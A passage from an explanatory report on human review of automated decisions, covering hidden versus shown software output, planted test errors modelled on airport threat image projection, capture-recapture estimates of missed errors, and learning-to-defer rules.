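Across all claims, review is worth about 12 dollars per claim with the output shown and less than 1 dollar with it hidden. But an agency would do better to hide the output on claims from self-employed people, where the software makes most of its errors. Reviewing only those claims, with the output hidden, would be worth about 15 dollars per claim averaged over all claims, and would take a fifth of the work. An agency that looked only at the averages for all claims would show the output every time.

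These rates go out of date. A model can become more accurate overall while a larger share of its remaining errors falls on cases that clinicians also get wrong, or clinicians may gradually learn to defer to it. Amoei and colleagues would therefore recalculate the four cells from samples of ordinary work and repeat the full audit after any substantial change to the model. They acknowledge that this will be hardest where suppliers update their models often.

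### Planting errors in live work

A test before launch can't show how reviewers will behave after a year of mostly correct outputs. An organisation can find out by planting known errors in the reviewers' ordinary work. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners, using a system called threat image projection that inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether it planted a threat. The screener then examines the bag again without the planted image.

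*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted errors can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Planted threats are a less reliable measure of how many real threats screeners find, since screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted ones.

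Threats planted in X-ray images to test screeners can look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 such images from an airport. In about one image in six, the threat was out of line with the objects around it, such as a bomb at an angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt lay straight. Screeners found these threats more easily. Without the misalignment, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%, so this flaw explains only a small part of the problem.

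Familiarity with the test images may matter more. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used about 1,000 threat images for each type of X-ray machine and replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Screeners found a rising share of the planted threats over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images.

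Planting threats also changes the behaviour it measures. People often miss things they almost never see, and planted threats are partly meant to keep screeners alert, so the catch rate may fall once the programme ends. Feedback is also risky, because a screener who has seen only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing.

The airport data also contained no usable count of false alarms, so they could not provide the wrongful override rate that an expected-cost model of machine-assisted review needs. The model needs a measure of anchoring too, but the X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners had no machine verdict to anchor on. The results support planting as a way to monitor how people search, but they can't show how much a machine's output influences their decisions.

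A benefits agency could plant old claims that its software got wrong, with names and dates changed. These would be better than randomly altered decisions, which are likely to be too easy to catch, as in the laboratory experiments. The agency would have to withdraw each planted claim before it led to a payment or refusal.

How many errors an agency needs to plant depends on what it wants to know. Buser and colleagues found that roughly 100 per screener were enough for a first rough comparison of individuals. By the final six months, when most screeners were finding nearly everything, the same comparison took 189 per screener. A caseworker who reviews 40 claims a day, 2% of them planted, would need about six months to reach 100. An office of 20 such caseworkers would reach 100 in just over a week, enough to measure an office-wide catch rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points.

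### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Both the audit and planted errors require cases with known answers, but capture-recapture tries to estimate how many errors remain undetected without using such cases. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch carry marks from the first, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Webster and Kemp note that the same reasoning applies whenever two or more people search for a limited number of things.

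Suppose that two caseworkers separately search the same claims for software errors and that someone confirms each error they report. Both find a of the errors, only the first caseworker finds b, and only the second finds c. Let x be the number that neither finds. The second caseworker found a share a/(a + b) of the errors that the first one found. If the two search independently, the second should also have found that share of the errors the first one missed, so c/(c + x) = a/(a + b). This gives

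x = bc/a

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records.

The formula fails when the caseworkers find the same errors hard to spot. In the table, the software has made 100 errors and each caseworker catches 70 of them.

| | Independent searches | Correlated searches (phi = 0.43) |
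|---|---|---|
| Both find the error | 49 | 58 |
| Only the first finds it | 21 | 12 |
| Only the second finds it | 21 | 12 |
| Neither finds it | 9 | 18 |
| Estimate of undetected errors, bc/a | 9 | 2.5 |

When the searches are correlated, the number of errors that both caseworkers miss doubles, but the estimate of that number falls from 9 to 2.5. The two lists overlap heavily because both contain the easy errors, and the formula gives a lower estimate when the overlap is larger. An agency whose caseworkers tend to miss the same errors could therefore wrongly conclude that review is working well.

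Counts from two caseworkers can't show whether their searches were independent. They supply only three numbers, and the method uses all three to work out the two catch rates and the total number of errors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Software engineers have run into the same problem when inspecting documents for defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, so the estimates are too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

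The Bohol study combined two closely linked official sources before comparing them with the church records, to deal with one obvious dependence. An agency could likewise treat two caseworkers who discuss their claims as a single reviewer. Even then, it should treat bc/a as a minimum estimate of undetected errors. If that minimum is already too high, the agency has a problem, but a low figure doesn't rule one out.

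### Deferral rules that account for how reviewers respond

Most deferral rules are trained on decisions people made without seeing the machine's output. An organisation that has completed both rounds of the audit can also train a rule on decisions made with the output. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* describes a method that predicts, for each case, the result of letting the AI decide, asking an unaided reviewer or asking a reviewer who sees the output. It then picks the option with the lowest expected loss, including the cost of review. Because that cost is used only in this last step, an organisation can change it without retraining the rule.

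The researchers tested the method on the recorded decisions of 159 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray experiment. When review was free, the rule brought the reported probabilities about 2.5 percentage points closer to the correct answers than using the best single option for every X-ray did. With a small charge for review, it sent 54% of cases to a radiologist for one finding and fewer than 2% for another. With a larger charge, it left every case to the AI. Nobody worked under the rule, however, and the test used only 65 X-rays. The method's other two tests relied at least partly on simulated people.

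*Should I stay or should I show?* addresses a simpler choice. A person always makes the decision, and the rule determines only whether to show the machine's advice. For a case x, the value of showing it is

error rate without the advice − error rate with the advice

and the rule shows the advice only where this value is positive and large enough to fit a limit on how often it may do so. Estimating the value requires at least two people's decisions on each training case, one made with the advice and one without. The randomised second round of the audit provides exactly these data.

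On recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, always showing the advice lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. The learned rule, limited to showing advice on 30% of emails, raised accuracy to 81%. Showing advice only on the emails with the most uncertain classifier predictions never did better than never showing it, because advice doesn't necessarily help on hard emails.

The researchers then tested the rule with 545 people. Participants identified noisy images correctly 80% of the time when the rule decided whether to show advice and 77% when they decided for themselves. On the email task, accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants followed 85% of the email advice that appeared automatically and 96% of the advice they requested. A rule trained on one way of delivering advice may therefore mispredict how people respond to another. The trial had no group that always saw the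 advice and no group that never saw it, so it can't show whether the rule beats those simpler policies in live use.

An organisation may also have several reviewers and several kinds of advice. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, developed a rule that chooses an expert and the advice to give them. For each expert, it finds the advice with the lowest expected loss plus fees, with no advice as one of the options. It then compares the experts, each with their best advice. The rule can choose an expert who is weaker alone if advice helps them enough.

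Training one rule to pick the expert and another to pick the advice, then multiplying their losses, can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first expert's expected cost is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. Montreuil and colleagues showed that a multiplied objective can favor the second expert, because the first expert's 0.90 cost with advice counts against that expert even though nobody would use the advice.

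The method needs every expert's answer without advice on every training case, plus their answers with each kind of advice on at least some cases. These answers are easy to collect from the experts in the tests, which were language models and statistical classifiers checking factual claims and detecting fraud. But a person who has seen advice can't forget it and judge the same case afresh. No one has tested the method with people yet, and even with machines its advantage over a standard alternative was small (an average loss of 0.576 against 0.584 in one comparison).

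Other methods adjust the advice for people who follow only some of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows how to calculate such recommendations. Suppose a full investigation of a claim would save 400 dollars, but caseworkers carry out only 40% of the investigations that the software recommends. A phone call would save 250 dollars, and they make 90% of the recommended calls. Recommending an investigation saves 160 dollars on average and recommending a call saves 225, so the software should recommend the call even though an investigation would save more if carried out.

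*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) covers the case when no one knows in advance how often people will follow a machine's advice. Its algorithm starts with the estimate that they always will, then corrects it using records of its advice and their actions. The paper proves a limit on how often the algorithm gives advice much worse than the best available. Proofs like this assume that people behave as the model describes, so they can't replace a trial.

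A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of normal mammograms read correctly fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule uses the time and whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. To train the rule, an organisation needs each reviewer's decisions in order, with the correct answers.

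Most of their tests used simulated reviewers, including a radiologist whose fatigue they exaggerated to make the methods easier to compare. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs. The rule improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over one that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. If the rule stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no new data on whether the reviewer has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending a case occasionally. They also warn that a record of past correctness may not fully capture anchoring. A reviewer who copies an accurate machine will usually be correct but will also repeat its errors.
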